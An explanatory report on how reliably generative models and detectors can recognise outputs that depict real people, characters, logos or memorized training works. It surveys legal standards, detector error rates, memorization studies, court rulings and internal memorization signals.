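# Can generative models reliably recognize when an output depicts a specific real person or protected work?

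## What exactly has to be recognized, and by whom?

Generative models produce images, video, audio or text on request, after training on large collections of existing material. Much of that material shows real people or belongs to someone, and some of it reappears in the models' outputs, such as a famous actor's face, a cartoon character, a company logo or a page of a novel. Before anyone can block such an output or warn the user about it, the model that made it (the generator) or a detector has to recognize it. A detector is any component that judges whether an output depicts a particular person or protected work. A protected work is a work, character or logo under copyright or trademark. A person's likeness is the set of features, such as face or voice, by which others can identify them.

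A user can get a protected character without naming it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They also tested 50 characters on Playground v2.5, an open image generator. Prompting with the characters' names produced about 60% of them, and descriptions of about 60 words that omitted the names produced about 48%.

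*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger test, which ran prompts about 201 celebrities, characters and logos through fourteen generators. Prompts that described the subject without naming it produced a recognizable protected subject 27–28% of the time on average, a lower but still considerable share. These prompts were unlike everyday requests because a language model had written each one to describe a particular subject. The prompt for Apple's logo, for example, described a stylized fruit with a bite taken out of its left side. The share among ordinary requests is presumably much lower, but neither study measured it.

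### Four questions about one picture

Someone looking at the plumber picture could ask whether it nearly copies an existing image, whether people would recognize Mario in it, whether it imitates the style of Nintendo's artists, and whether it is unlawful. These questions can have different answers and require different methods to answer, though people often treat them as one.

Near-copying is a relation between an output and an original, so anyone who has the original can compare the two and measure the difference. For example, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, a May 2025 report, describes a model that, when prompted with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", returns an image almost identical to a portrait in its training data.

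An output can depict a recognizable character without copying any existing picture. Mario knitted in wool, or seen from behind on a bicycle, is still Mario. As He and colleagues point out, characters behave like general concepts that appear in many poses, sizes and variations, which makes it hard to apply methods designed for near-verbatim copies. The same is true of an actor's face shown at a new angle and age.

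Recognition also depends on who is looking. Nearly everyone knows Mickey Mouse, but someone may generate a minor manga character without recognizing him, even though the manga's readers would. Hoag and colleagues included less famous subjects because users are less likely to notice them and so more likely to publish them by accident. A private individual may be recognizable only to family, colleagues and classmates. Anyone building a detector for "recognizable people" therefore has to decide whose recognition counts, and using a list of celebrities is only one way to do that.

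Style is even less tied to a specific work, because a picture can have a living painter's palette and brushwork without containing any figure or composition the painter made.

Whether an output is unlawful depends partly on what it shows. Copyright covers original works, and in the United States it can cover a character as well as individual pictures of it. The U.S. Copyright Office considers outputs that closely replicate film stills, copyrightable characters or news text likely to infringe the right of reproduction. Logos fall mainly under trademark law, which focuses on whether buyers will be confused about whose goods they are getting. Most US states protect a person's likeness through a right of publicity, which lets people stop others from profiting from their identity, and many other countries have comparable personality rights.

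The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (July 2024) describes how the right of publicity varies from state to state. Many state laws cover only commercial uses. Protection after death lasts 20 years in Virginia and 100 in Indiana, so the same picture of a dead actor can be actionable in one state but not in the other. Indiana's law covers gestures and mannerisms. Illinois's covers any attribute that identifies a person to an "ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener", which comes close to making recognition the legal standard. The Office recommended a federal right against unauthorized digital replicas. States have kept adding their own laws, some with criminal penalties, according to *Is This Real?*, an overview published by the law firm Wiley in September 2026.

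Artistic style has no such general protection. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work because it protects expression, not ideas. But an output "in the style of" an artist may also copy protectible elements of a particular work, and selling it as the artist's own may amount to passing off. The right of publicity may apply when the public closely identifies a style with one performer. The Office also cites an opposing view from the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, who argues that some of what people call style is sometimes copyrightable.

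Two American cases in the Office's account show that legal claims can depend on things a face detector doesn't measure. A New York court found that a Christian Dior advertisement infringed Jacqueline Onassis's right of publicity by using a look-alike. Samsung used a robot in a blonde wig and long gown, turning large letters on a game-show set. A federal appeals court held that this evoked the presenter Vanna White strongly enough for her to bring a claim, even though Samsung used neither her name nor her picture. Conversely, many recognizable depictions are lawful. The subject may have granted a licence, the use may be news reporting, which California's statute exempts, or the picture may be a permissible parody.

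He and colleagues note that courts decide infringement case by case and on several grounds, so programmers have no universal numerical definition of it. They ask instead whether a generated character is similar enough to an existing one that people would recognize it as that character. A "yes" makes infringement more likely in many jurisdictions but does not establish it. Hoag and colleagues likewise state that their detector's judgment is not a legal conclusion.

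Litigants have less reason to separate recognizing a character from recognizing infringement. Warner Bros. Discovery's complaint against an image-generation company, *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produces Superman, Batman and Flash. It also alleges that Midjourney's service for a time refused to animate many pictures of the studio's characters, and that this was possible only because Midjourney recognized that the outputs infringed. If the service did refuse, something in it could identify Batman, or a request for Batman, but that does not show that anyone had concluded the picture was unlawful. Midjourney maintains that such pictures are lawful. *Scooby-Doo and the Case of Stolen IP* reports that its defence in Disney's parallel suit rests on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. The parties also disagree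 about how to read a Supreme Court ruling on secondary liability, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, and inspecting the images could not settle that question. The court has since joined the two suits, and at the end of September 2026 the parties were still arranging how Midjourney would hand over its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

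### Who does the checking

A person or system could recognize Mario at four points: in the generator, in a check on the prompt, in a check on the finished output, or after publication. A guardrail is a check that can stop an output from reaching the user, and commercial services combine guardrails in different ways.

A prompt check examines only the words of the request. It takes little compute and runs before the generator does, but a list of forbidden names will not catch "videogame, plumber". It can also flag a prompt when the resulting picture would not show the named character. In the test on Playground v2.5, about 40% of the characters failed to appear even when the researchers asked for them by name.

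An output check works from the image itself, and much depends on what its designers ask it to identify. He et al. asked their detector whether one given character was present in an image. Hoag et al. used a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, and withheld both the subject's name and the prompt. The model had to say whether the image contained any character, celebrity or logo, and which. This open-ended question is harder, and a guardrail in use has to answer it because nobody knows beforehand that, for example, an image of a plumber will turn out to show Mario.

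An image generator must have stored something about Mario to draw him, but it can learn to draw a character without learning to report that it has drawn him.

Rights holders know their own catalogue and which licences they have granted, information that a detector inside the service may lack. But they have a stake in the answer, and they can check an output only after it is published. Sometimes an outsider recognizes the work first. Time Extension's *This Is from Zelda, If You Didn't Know* (2026) describes test footage for a video game whose assets, by the developers' account, came entirely from an AI pipeline. The concept artist Reid Southen spotted the Triforce, the triangular emblem of Nintendo's Zelda series, and the footage also contained the series' music.

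People outside a service often cannot tell which check blocked a request. When a commercial generator refused a prompt, Hoag and colleagues received only an error code for content moderation. The refusal might have come from a list of names, a classifier that read the prompt, or a classifier that examined the finished image and suppressed it.

### Similarity scores and thresholds

Many detectors compare an output with a gallery, the set of enrolled people or works. They first convert each item into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

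cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their vector lengths, so that only their direction matters. With invented embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Real embeddings commonly have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The formula also works for text. He and colleagues used it to rank keywords by their closeness to a character's name, to find the words most likely to produce the character.

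How close two images are in an embedding depends on how its designers trained it, so a similarity score measures at most the kind of likeness the embedding was built to capture. An embedding for faces should be unaffected by lighting and hairstyle, one for finding copies by cropping and compression, and one for style by the subject. The woollen Mario might be far from every Nintendo image in an embedding built to find copies, but near them in one built for characters.

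The detector reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of true cases that the detector flags, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of innocent outputs that it flags. A larger gallery also raises the false positive rate, because every enrolled subject is another chance of a false match. Suppose that a single comparison produces a false match once in a million times and that the gallery holds 10,000 subjects. If the errors are independent, an innocent output has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, of matching at least one subject.

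### What a 1% error rate does

Even with a 1% false positive rate, most of a detector's flags can be wrong if few outputs depict a protected subject. If a hypothetical service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 depict a protected subject, a detector with 95% recall and that false positive rate would flag about 950 outputs correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

| | Depicts a protected subject | Does not | Total |
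|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 950 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 9,990 innocent outputs. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 950/10,940, or about 9%. Overall accuracy is a useless guide here because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

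The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of outputs that really do depict a protected subject. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If one output in ten depicted a protected subject, the same detector would reach a precision of about 91%. It would reach nearly 99% on a test set with the same mix as the one Hoag and colleagues built to choose their detector, where 6,885 of 14,809 images were positive. Precision on a balanced test set can therefore be a very poor guide to how many of a service's flags would be correct. If one output in a thousand depicted a protected subject, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, with recall unchanged, for half of the flags to be correct.

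Whether a precision of 9% is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged output and how much harm each kind of error does. If the service blocks everything the detector flags, it prevents 950 depictions but also withholds 9,990 innocent pictures. This is better than having no detector only if letting one depiction through does more than about ten and a half times the harm of one wrongful block. Most people would put the ratio far higher for a sexual image of a real person made without consent, but they might well put it lower for a cartoon mouse on a child's birthday card.

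Calling a detector reliable therefore means almost nothing unless we specify the use, the base rate and the consequences of each kind of error. A service might instead send the 10,940 flagged outputs to human reviewers, who would need about 91 hours at half a minute each. If it only showed the user a notice, a false alarm would cause a moment's irritation. If it paid a royalty on every match, nine in ten payments would go to the wrong people, and it would need a much higher threshold, even if that meant missing many real cases.

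## How often do generators reproduce particular works from their training data?

The worked example above assumed that one output in a thousand depicts a protected subject. Researchers have measured actual rates for close copies of training examples. Their figures differ enormously, partly because the generators differ and partly because each team uses its own definition of a copy.

### Why a model stores some examples

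A model memorizes a training example when it stores the example well enough to reproduce it closely. Most research on memorization in image generators concerns diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In training, these models learn to predict the noise added to existing pictures. If the same picture appears often enough, storing it is an effective way to predict the noise.

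Repetition in the training data is the best-documented cause of reproduction. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, mostly when its training set contained at least 100 near-copies of them. They searched among heavily duplicated pictures, so this figure probably overstates how much repetition is needed before a model reproduces a picture.

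Copying also occurs without duplicates. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained one diffusion model on 300 celebrity photographs and another on 3,000, and both copied their training photographs. A model trained on the full collection of 30,000 produced faces similar to the originals but not identical. Duplicates and small training sets both cause a model to train on the same picture many times.

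Captions also affect copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, a second paper by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), found that copying was common in models that took text prompts, while models generating without text often did not copy. *TACO* (2026), a paper on locating memorized content, explains that a specific caption can strengthen the link between an image and the words that retrieve it. In Somepalli and colleagues' first study, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a Stable Diffusion prompt reproduced a particular sofa from the training set about 20% of the time.

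### Two counts for one image generator

Nasr and colleagues used a strict definition of a copy. They compared two images *a* and *b* pixel by pixel, with *d* the number of values in each image:

distance(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *d* )

The distance between an output and a training image ranges from 0 to 1, and an output counted as a copy if that distance was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG at quality level 50 produces a distance of about 0.02 from the original.

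The researchers generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated training images, 175 million in all. Because different starting noise should normally produce different pictures, they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 outputs were nearly identical, then compared those outputs with the training images. They found 94 copies under the strict definition and, after inspecting the images by eye, 109 in total, or roughly one for every 3,200 captions. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz was among them, and 58% of the extracted images were photographs of a recognizable person.

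The choice of captions raised this rate, but it was lowered by the search method, which would miss any copy that appeared in fewer than ten of the 500 attempts.

Somepalli and colleagues tested the same version of Stable Diffusion with a looser definition of replication, under which an output counts if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that also appears in a training image, identical apart from minor variations. They generated pictures from 9,000 randomly chosen training captions and compared them with 12 million training images, using an embedding built to detect copies. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5. The team found a significant amount of copying in this group but did not confirm every case.

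The study whose conditions most favored copying found it for about 0.03% of captions, while the study that sampled at random found possible copying in 1.88% of single outputs. Much of the gap must come from how the studies define copying. If a generator reproduces a furnished room and changes only the painting on the wall, Somepalli and colleagues would count the room as a copy, but the picture as a whole may not count as one in a pixel comparison.

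The 1.88% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, and they know of copies from outside that portion, including one of Munch's *The Scream*. But they used captions from the training set as prompts, which may trigger more copying than other prompts would and so inflate the figure. They could not correct for this because nobody has a standard sample of typical prompts.

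Pixel distance can also produce false matches. When Nasr and colleagues trained sixteen small models on a collection of tiny photographs, a distance threshold of 0.05 mostly matched blue skies and green landscapes with one another, so they instead checked whether an output was unusually close to one training image compared with that image's other near neighbours. By that measure, the models reproduced 1,280 training images in about a million outputs.

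They also tested Google's Imagen, which had 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) against Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Imagen reproduced 23 of 1,000 images, but these were the most duplicated of all, so the rate is not comparable with Stable Diffusion's 109 in 350,000. A better comparison used unusual images. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, and each of the three appeared only once in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. The larger model seems to have memorized more, but it had also trained for longer on a smaller dataset, so size may not be the only reason.

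### Newer image and video models

Some developers have since removed duplicates from their training sets. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that verbatim copying is much rarer in the resulting models, and therefore tests Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for "template" copying. Webster (2023) introduced that term in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* for outputs that reproduce a training picture largely intact but vary part of it. Webster found such outputs even from systems with deduplicated training data, and extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. Removing near-identical pictures can presumably still leave hundreds that show the same room with a different rug.

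The amount of copying an audit finds can depend heavily on the test it uses. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) audited Stable Diffusion 2 using a published list of prompts said to trigger memorized images, and recovered 164 source images, mostly product photographs from a flooring company. It tested whether the outputs were closer to their own source image than chance would explain, and could not certify any of the 164 as copied. A fixed similarity threshold would have flagged 22. When the audit grouped the sources into 56 families and compared the outputs with whole families, the outputs for 27 families were closer to their own family than chance would explain.

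The measured reproduction rates for the same generator were therefore 0% of the images, 13% of the images and 48% of the families. The 0% may be partly an artefact, because the audit found the sources by matching captions, which is less reliable than searching for the images themselves. Still, the family result fits Webster's account that a model stores a layout shared by many pictures.

There is little evidence about more recent generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, as the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorized prompts. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) included the newer SDXL but found few verified examples to test, so the researchers trained SDXL further on 51 images to make it memorize them.

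Video research has a similar limitation. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes additions to an open video model, each trained on a single clip, such as one of breaking waves, until the outputs settled on that clip. A video model can evidently be made to reproduce a clip, but the experiment doesn't measure how often normally trained models do so. No one seems to have published that rate for a current commercial video generator.

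### Books in language models

Researchers can measure copying more exactly in text because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used these probabilities to test 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several of the models' developers had used for training. The team picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta.

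They divided passages of 100 tokens in two, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

One pass of the passage through the model yields all fifty factors, so there is no need to generate text thousands of times to look for a match. Even if the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, their product, *p*, is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and defined coverage as the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted continuation.

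A model might assign a passage high probability because the prose is predictable, not because it memorized the book, so the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. On one of the Books3 titles, Phi 4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only widely repeated passages, such as lines from the King James Bible. Chance matches therefore explain very little of what the researchers found.

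Most models memorized little of most books. The exceptions were extreme, as coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* shows at three minimum values of *p*:

| Book | Model | *p* ≥ 1% | *p* ≥ 10% | *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter* | Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
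| *Harry Potter* | Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Memorization varies widely between books, so averages can be misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but practically all of *1984*. Model size explains some of the variation between models, but models of similar size also differed. Coverage of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Prompt length also matters. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt contained 800 tokens of the book instead of 50.

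Cooper and colleagues also tested whether a model could produce a whole book rather than fragments. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated almost the entire book, continuing from its own earlier output. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that commercial models can also reproduce text from books, although extraction does not always succeed.

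### From extraction to ordinary use

The number of copies users receive depends on what they type. A service that handles *N* requests is expected to produce *N* × *q* × *p* copies, where *q* is the share of requests containing a prompt that can trigger a copy and *p* is the probability that such a prompt produces one. Extraction studies estimate *p* but mostly not *q*.

*q* must be tiny for many books. Cooper and colleagues point out that extracting a whole book in 50-token pieces would require already having half of its text and making perhaps a thousand attempts for each piece. Anyone who wants a pirated novel has easier ways to get one. Similarly, most Stable Diffusion users have no reason to type the exact caption of a flooring advertisement.

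Song lyrics are different because people ask for them. Förster's (2026) lecture slides on a German case against OpenAI give an example of the prompts at issue, which translates as "What are the lyrics of [song]?" If such a simple question returns the protected text, ordinary use produces copies. Extraction is therefore a better predictor of everyday copying when the successful prompt is closer to something a user would write.

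The number of copies also depends on how many requests a service handles. Suppose one request in a million could trigger a copy, and one in ten of those does. A service with 100 million requests a day would then produce about ten copies daily, although hardly any users would ever see one. At that base rate, the detector from the earlier example would be right about once in every 100,000 flags.

### What courts have made of memorization

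In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, the German music collecting society, over the lyrics of nine songs. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court accepted that comparing an original with the output of a simple prompt can prove memorization. It also held that memorization is itself a reproduction under German copyright law, because the model holds the work in a fixed form that can be made perceptible again. The order covers both the model and its outputs, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that an appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

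In July 2026, the same court again ruled largely in GEMA's favour, in a case against the American music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, as in the earlier case, relatively simple prompts reproduced the works, and the court treated their storage in the model as reproduction. This judgment is not final either (Reed Smith, 2026).

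The High Court in London reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion. Getty Images had sued the model's developer, Stability AI, and the judge found in November 2025 that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette. Getty won only on narrow trademark points, which the law firm CMS attributes to isolated outputs that reproduced iStock and Getty Images watermarks.

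Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. The Court of Appeal hearing was due in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The two courts differed partly because they had different evidence. The Munich judges had lyrics that simple prompts had produced, while the London ruling concerned particular Getty works. The London ruling does not show that Stable Diffusion stores no images, and the 109 extracted pictures are strong evidence that it stores some. But the courts also seem to disagree about what a model's parameters are. The London judge described them purely as the product of learned patterns, while the Munich court considered it enough that someone could get the work back out.

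A pending case at the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company v Google Ireland, may not resolve this. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the Advocate General's opinion of November 2026 concerns a chatbot that retrieves press articles when a user asks a question, so the model need not have memorized them. According to Hong in Courthouse News, Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that statistical systems cannot completely rule out reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles.

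Cooper and colleagues see problems for both AI companies and authors in U.S. copyright lawsuits. A company cannot truthfully say that its model contains only statistical correlations if the model can reproduce *Harry Potter*. Authors who sue as a class must show a common injury, which is difficult because memorization varies from book to book, even among works by the same author.

### Recognizable without being a copy

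Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "A Photograph of Barack Obama" and got an entirely recognizable picture of him. The picture's distance from every training image was above 0.3, twice their limit for calling an image a copy, so they did not count it as memorized.

A model trained on many different photographs of the same person can be expected to draw that person's face in scenes that were never photographed. Lighting, clothes and background change between photographs, but the face stays much the same, so a model that associates the face with the name can predict all of the photographs better than one that has stored a single photograph. A model can learn Mario's cap and moustache in the same way. It may also learn Getty's watermark this way, since the same mark appears on a great many unrelated pictures.

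Removing duplicate images from the training data does little to stop a model from generating recognizable characters. A deduplicated training set can still contain thousands of distinct pictures of Mario, and that variety helps the model learn the character apart from any one picture. A detector that searched only for near-copies of training images would therefore miss many recognizable characters. It would also flag some outputs that no viewer would recognize, such as a reproduced photograph of a carpet.

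## Can a model tell from its own internal signals that it is copying?

Searching for near-copies requires the original images. An alternative is to monitor the generator's internal computation, which may differ when it reproduces a memorized image rather than generating a new one. Researchers have found several signals of this kind in diffusion models, but an engineer has to measure them because the model does not report that it is copying.

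### How strongly the prompt pulls

At each step, a text-to-image diffusion model usually predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, and the generator exaggerates it to make the picture follow the prompt more closely:

guided prediction = ε(*x*ₜ, ∅) + *s* × [ε(*x*ₜ, *p*) − ε(*x*ₜ, ∅)]

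Here *x*ₜ is the noisy picture at step *t*, *p* is the prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt, ε is the model's noise prediction and *s* is the guidance strength.

The starting noise normally determines much of the layout, but a memorized prompt leads to the same picture from almost any start. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reasoned that such a prompt must pull unusually hard. They measured the pull as the average size of the bracketed term over *T* steps:

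*d* = (1/*T*) Σ ‖ε(*x*ₜ, *p*) − ε(*x*ₜ, ∅)‖

A high *d* suggests memorization. The generator computes both predictions anyway, so the measurement adds almost no work.

They tested it on 500 prompts that Webster had found to trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1, and on 2,000 captions, user prompts and random strings that they assumed did not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing. With one image and only the first step, the signal had an AUC of 0.960 and a recall of 76% at a 1% false positive rate, and took 0.2 seconds. With four images and the first ten steps, the AUC rose to 0.998 and the recall to 98.2%. The older approach, which generates many images and checks whether they are nearly identical, took about 40 seconds with sixteen finished images and had an AUC of 0.934 and a recall of 52%.

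A service could therefore stop generating a copy before most of the picture has formed. But if copying is rare, most of its flags would be wrong with a 1% false positive rate, as in the earlier worked example.

The same measurement can show which words cause the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how much each word of the prompt would have to change to lower the measured value. Replacing the two most important words greatly reduced copying, while extensive changes to the others did not. The important words were sometimes symbols or seemingly trivial words that a person would struggle to pick out, and removing an artist's name could fail to stop the copying.

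### Newer signals

Later researchers have looked for faster or more accurate signals. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, combined the size of the prompt's pull with its direction. They found that in memorized cases, when little noise remains, the prompt tends to push the picture in the direction the model would have taken without it. They compared their signal with three others, including one by Ren and colleagues that uses the model's attention to the words of the prompt and one by Jeon and colleagues that measures how sharply the model's probabilities peak around one picture. The results below show recall at a 1% false positive rate, using one image per prompt.

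| Signal | AUC, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Recall, 1.4 | AUC, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Recall, 2.0 | Seconds per ten prompts, 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to words | 0.846 | 11.6% | 0.848 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Size of pull | 0.976 | 89.6% | 0.948 | 73.9% | 0.40 |
| Sharpness | 0.987 | 90.8% | 0.959 | 74.0% | 5.40 |
| Size and direction | 0.994 | 93.5% | 0.953 | 79.1% | 1.10 |

The gains over the 2024 signal are modest. That signal's recall was 76% in the original test and almost 90% here, apparently because the two tests used different ordinary prompts. This gap in recall is larger than any improvement in the table.

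Newer signals do not always outperform older ones. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) reports 92.7% recall for its own signal on Stable Diffusion 2, and 96.7% for the 2024 signal when measured at the last step. *Broken Memories* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.999 for detection based on abnormally sized changes between consecutive steps, which takes about 0.01 seconds per image.

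Other work tries to find which part of a picture is copied, such as a memorized sofa in an otherwise new room. *JaRS* (Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) measures how the model's estimate of the finished picture responds to small changes in the noisy input. Let *J*ᵢⱼ be the change in pixel *i* of the estimate per unit of change in pixel *j* of the input. For a blank wall of *N* pixels, the model can estimate each pixel by averaging all *N*, so every *J*ᵢⱼ is 1/*N*. In a memorized region, the model returns the stored pixels almost regardless of the input, so every *J*ᵢⱼ is close to 0.

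An earlier method used only *J*ᵢᵢ, a pixel's response to itself. For a large wall this is also close to 0, so the method needed a second measurement to tell walls from copies. Adding up all the responses separates them directly:

Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ = *N* × (1/*N*) = 1 for the wall, and about 0 for the copy.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, this method flags a memorized prompt after 5 of 50 denoising steps and maps the copied region after 15. It also works on models that take no prompt, where there is no prompt influence to measure.

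### What a high score means

Nearly all these tests label prompts rather than pictures, and memorized prompts look different from ordinary ones. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on short runs of characters from the prompts, and it separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.986. Counting capital letters alone gave 0.968. The memorized prompts are presumably easy to spot because many are web captions full of titles and product names. The 2024 signal scored 0.985 on the same prompts, so the text classifier did as well without running the image generator.

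The signal may partly reflect how the prompts are written. Stable Diffusion pads each prompt to a fixed length with filler tokens. When Jaziri and colleagues hid the filler from the model, the 2024 signal's AUC fell to 0.668 and its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 90.8% to 27.5%. But hiding the filler may also have reduced copying. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) weaken the filler as part of a method for preventing copies. A test that labels only prompts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

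Mahajan and colleagues used labels that show which prompts had produced copies. Of 400 supposedly memorized test prompts, 181 gave no verified copy in four attempts. Most signals separated the prompts that did produce copies from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the signals respond to copying. But they also ranked the 181 above ordinary prompts about nine times in ten. Some of the 181 might produce a copy with more attempts, but for a service deciding whether to show one particular picture, many flags on these prompts would be false alarms.

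A strong pull doesn't have to produce a copy, either. Joo and colleagues reduced copying by spreading the model's attention more evenly over the prompt, and copying stayed low even when they restored the pull to its original strength.

Jaziri and colleagues ran a cleaner test that used no prompts and checked every output. They trained a model on 4,096 celebrity photographs and labelled an output as memorized if it was much closer to one training photograph than to the rest. Their own signal, which estimates how many independent directions the model's prediction responds to, had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 as training progressed. At the earliest stage they tested, 7.7% of outputs were copies, a much higher share than in ordinary use, yet the signal's precision, averaged over different levels of recall, was only about 50%.

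### What these signals cannot identify

Even a perfect memorization signal would not identify the copied work or its owner. A developer could try to find the work by searching the training data for the user's prompt, but Webster found cases where the copied picture was paired with a different caption. The signal also does not distinguish a reproduced carpet advertisement from a reproduced film still.

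A character learned from thousands of different pictures is harder to detect, because the prompt does not pull the output towards any single stored picture. The signal should therefore stay low, as it should for the recognizable but uncopied picture of Barack Obama described earlier. The tests above used prompts tied to particular training images, so they do not show how often the signal misses such characters.

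The signals are also of little use when a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a picture of her on a beach. Her likeness comes from the upload, so the model can produce a recognizable portrait without repeating anything from its training data.

### Testing a model with and without a work

Man, Wei and Chen (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, test for a face, building or style of painting instead of a single stored picture. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes what an algorithm outputs. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, an algorithm *M* has to satisfy

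Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every set of possible outputs *S*. Here ε and δ are small numbers that set how much the output may depend on the record (this ε is unrelated to the noise prediction above). Man and colleagues turn the guarantee around. They say that a model infringes a work if some outputs are far more likely with the work in the training data than without it.

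Checking directly whether a model has learned a work would mean training it again without the work, which is too expensive. One alternative is to collect three to six pictures of the subject and make two altered copies of the model, one trained further on the pictures and one trained to unlearn them. An embedding then measures how similar each copy's outputs are to the original model's. The subject scores high if unlearning changes the outputs a lot and further training changes them little, as one would expect if the model had already learned the subject.

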